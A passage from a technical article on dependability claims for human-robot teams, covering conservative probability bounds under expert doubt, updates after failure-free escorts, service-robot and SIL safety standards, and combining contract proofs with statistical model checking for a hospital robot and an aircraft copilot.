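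The model version needs to be reported because the group changed its fatigue equation after the 2020 escort study, and that alone can change a collapse from likely to impossible in the model. The treatment of open choices can matter just as much.

Published papers have gaps too. In the 2020 study, Lestingi and colleagues explain where most of their parameters come from. They took the robot's speed from the TurtleBot2's specifications and gave the patient the same speed because the patient has to follow the robot. But they report neither the number of runs nor the confidence level in their results section.

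### Putting a number on doubt

Even the complete statement describes only the model. To make a claim about the ward, the designer must also judge how far the model can be trusted. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple way to include that judgement.

Let P be the unknown probability that a real escort fails, meaning that it violates the property. An expert believes that P is at most y, but has a doubt x, which is their probability that P is higher. They are unwilling to say anything more. The worst case that fits this belief puts P at exactly y with probability 1 − x, and at 1 with probability x, so that every escort fails. The probability that the next escort fails is then at most

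(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

With x and y both at 0.05, this is 0.0975. An expert who is 95% sure that the failure probability is at most 5% can therefore support a claim of just under 10%. If the expert's belief is reasonable, the hospital can use that number in a wider calculation as if it were the true failure probability, and be sure it is conservative.

The bound cannot be smaller than x. If the expert's doubt x is 0.20 and y is 0.05, the bound is 0.24. A better robot that reduces y to 0.01 lowers the bound only to 0.208, and even a model with no failures leaves it at 0.20.

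Bishop and colleagues wrote the paper to test a common piece of reasoning. An assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, and so treats the much weaker claim that it is below 10⁻³ as certain. By their formula, the assessor can only claim about 10⁻², which is ten times worse than 10⁻³. To claim 10⁻³ from a belief that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in that belief.

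### Why the doubt is not 1 minus the confidence level

Running SMC at 95% confidence does not justify setting x to 0.05 and y to the upper limit for failure, because x must also include doubt about the model's inputs, such as the compliance probability. Otherwise, the designer could remove nearly all doubt by simulating for longer. Ten million runs at 99.9999% confidence would make x one in a million, even if the compliance probability were still a guess.

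The confidence level accounts only for sampling from the model. The doubt x is a degree of belief about real escorts, so it must also cover errors in the model and the property. Even with a perfect model, converting a confidence level into a degree of belief requires a prior. Bishop and colleagues state that after 4,602 failure-free demands on a system (occasions on which it has to act), there is a probability of only 0.01 that its failure probability is above 10⁻³. This assumes a flat prior. The zero-failure confidence bound would need 4,603 demands, so the two methods give almost the same result in this case.

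A more sensible procedure is to set y somewhat above the SMC limit and ask how likely the model is to be wrong by more than the margin between them. If the simulations give an upper limit of 0.02 and the designer sets y at 0.05, x is the probability that the true value is more than three percentage points above the limit. The hand-made hospital model was 6 to 21 points too optimistic when simulated people did things it left out, so x should probably be large.

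Expensive assessments can also fail badly. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. A designer who writes x = 0.001 for a new kind of robot, with no data on patients, is probably choosing that number only because it supports the claim.

### Learning from failure-free operation

The worst case behind the bound is that every escort fails, so a single successful one rules it out. After n successes in a row, Bishop and colleagues again look for the most pessimistic prior that fits the expert's belief. It still puts probability 1 − x on y, but the remaining x now goes on some value z below 1, chosen to make the updated failure probability as high as possible:

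[(1 − x)y(1 − y)ⁿ + xz(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ].

If z is very high, the n successes would have been unlikely, so the data nearly eliminate it. If z is only just above y, it does little damage. Applying the formula to the escort, with y = 0.05, gives these bounds:

| Successful escorts in a row | Initial doubt 0.05 | Initial doubt 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.062 | 0.103 |
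| 5 | 0.053 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.058 |
| 30 | 0.051 | 0.053 |

So the initial doubt matters much less after ten successful escorts. By then the worst value of z is about 0.14, and the remaining danger is a robot that fails about one time in seven. The hospital could have a nurse walk with the robot during the first ten escorts.

The escorts must be real, and typical of later use. Ten with volunteers on a quiet afternoon don't count as ten with patients during visiting hours. Somebody must also recognise every failure when it happens. The bound covers only the next escort, and Bishop and colleagues warn against simply multiplying it up for a series. (By Jensen's inequality, doing so errs on the safe side. With x and y at 0.05, it gives a 36% chance that ten new escorts all succeed, while the correct worst case is 57%.)

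However many successes there are, the bound can drop below y only if the expert believes the system might be completely free of faults. This belief would be absurd for the punctuality of a mission in which people stop at random, but it is reasonable for a simple rule in the robot's software, such as never setting off without enough charge. Bishop and colleagues suggest that formal verification can support it. With y = 0.0005, x = 0.01 and 100 failure-free demands, their bound is 0.000537 if the expert gives a fault-free system a probability of 0, 0.000278 if the probability is 0.5, and 0.000080 if it is 0.9.

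### What safety standards ask for

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for service robots, was first published in 2014. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft in the approval phase. Intertek, a testing company, already calls the new edition "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*.

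An earlier draft of that edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers personal and professional service robots but excludes medical devices. A robot that only shows patients the way is probably covered. One that monitors fatigue and decides when a patient must rest might be closer to a medical device, so the manufacturer should settle whether the standard applies before collecting evidence. The standard is mainly about human safety, so an estimate of punctuality would contribute little to compliance.

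The draft calls for verification and validation for each hazard, with separate clauses on autonomous decisions, navigation and people's awareness of the robot. The manufacturer sets the required performance of safety functions based on how severe the harm would be, how probable it is and whether it can be avoided. SMC could help to estimate that probability. But neither the official summary nor the draft's scope mentions simulation, so a manufacturer who wants to rely on simulation should agree with the assessor beforehand which clauses it can support and what physical tests must accompany it. The draft also tells manufacturers to consider whether the numbers in some of the standards it cites, including one on how fast parts of the body approach a machine, suit elderly people and children.

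For control systems, the draft follows ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. IEC 62061 is a machinery standard that uses the safety integrity levels (SILs) of the general standard IEC 61508. Pilz, which makes safety equipment, lists the permitted rates of dangerous random hardware failures on its page *IEC 62061*. The last column applies the zero-failure bound to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free operation to show the upper end at 95% confidence |
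|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |

A mission estimate can't directly replace these figures. They describe how often the hardware behind one safety function fails, while the hospital models describe how often a whole team finishes on time, assuming the robot never breaks down. The units also differ. One injury in a million 50-second escorts is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour of escorting. That rate is outside all three ranges, but an injury rate and a hardware failure rate are different things.

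Showing by simulation that a safety function's failure probability is low enough is not sufficient to reach a safety integrity level (SIL) under IEC 61508. According to the engineering company ABB, the function must also meet limits on its architecture, such as how many hardware faults it tolerates, and requirements on how engineers designed and implemented it.

Bishop and colleagues found that the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 gave no guidance on how confident an assessor must be that a system is within its safety integrity level. British nuclear experts had faced this problem in the early 1990s with Sizewell B, a reactor whose main protection system ran on software. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler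 hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the weaker claim based on the development process and analysis of the code. Extensive testing supported it only after they had licensed the reactor.

A hospital with an unconvincing estimate could do the same. If an alarm calls a nurse whenever a patient is overdue, the safety argument needs a less demanding claim about the robot, and that claim may be easier to justify than a lower x.

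### What a logical proof adds

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) used proof instead of sampling for a software copilot in a small passenger aircraft for city flights. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The copilot compares GPS with two other position sensors, warns the pilot that GPS is unreliable and recommends another sensor. The pilot can agree or disagree, and makes the final decision.

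The researchers wrote a contract for each team member, stating what that member guarantees. The copilot guarantees, among other things, that it will keep using the active sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and a reliable one is available. The pilot guarantees a response to every alert at the next time step. The researchers then used a tool called AGREE to prove that, if both keep their contracts, the team has nine desired properties. For example, if the pilot disagrees with an alert, the active sensor doesn't change.

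Such a proof covers every run that the contracts allow, however rare, so it has no sampling error. But it doesn't establish how often pilots do what the contracts require of them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues note that a busy pilot may not respond, and leave missing and late responses to future work. One of the nine properties is that the operator responds to alerts, which the contracts already assume.

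The proof also depends on what "reliable" means. The copilot counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close to that reported by at least one other sensor. If two sensors are wrong in the same way, the copilot will count both as reliable and warn the pilot about the correct one. The team can then satisfy its contracts even though the aircraft is not where those two sensors place it.

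The researchers also had to check that the copilot program satisfies its contract. They translated the program's rules into the language of nuXmv, another model checker, and ran 50 queries over two scenarios. The queries revealed mistakes, including a throttle that could exceed its maximum. The contract refers to a recommended sensor, which the program didn't represent, so the researchers checked the closest equivalent. They found that the program switched sensors without checking whether the new one was reliable, although the contract required that check.

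### Combining proof and simulation

The proof shows that the team can't violate the property in a flight where everyone keeps their contract. Violations can therefore occur only in the other flights:

P(violation) ≤ P(someone breaks their contract).

SMC can estimate the right-hand side from a model of how quickly pilots answer under different workloads. Suppose the copilot always keeps its contract, and SMC shows, at 95% confidence, that the pilot misses or delays an answer in at most 3% of flights. The property then fails in at most 3% of flights in the model, and the designer doesn't have to simulate every rare combination of sensor errors. The bound may be very loose, since most late answers probably do no harm.

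If an expert gives a 10% probability that real pilots miss answers more often than this, and a 2% probability that the program breaks its contract, x is at most 0.12. With y = 0.03, the probability of a violation in the next flight is at most about 0.146. Testing real pilots in a flight simulator could reduce the first doubt, and matching the contract more closely to the program could reduce the second.

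For the hospital escort, the designer could prove that the orchestrator sends a stop command within one checking interval whenever the fatigue reading passes its limit, then use SMC to estimate how often the patient obeys in time. "In time" has to mean the same thing in both analyses. If the proof assumes that the patient stops within one second and the simulation counts any stop within five, the two results can't be combined, because a patient who takes three seconds counts as obeying in time in the simulation but violates the proof's assumption.
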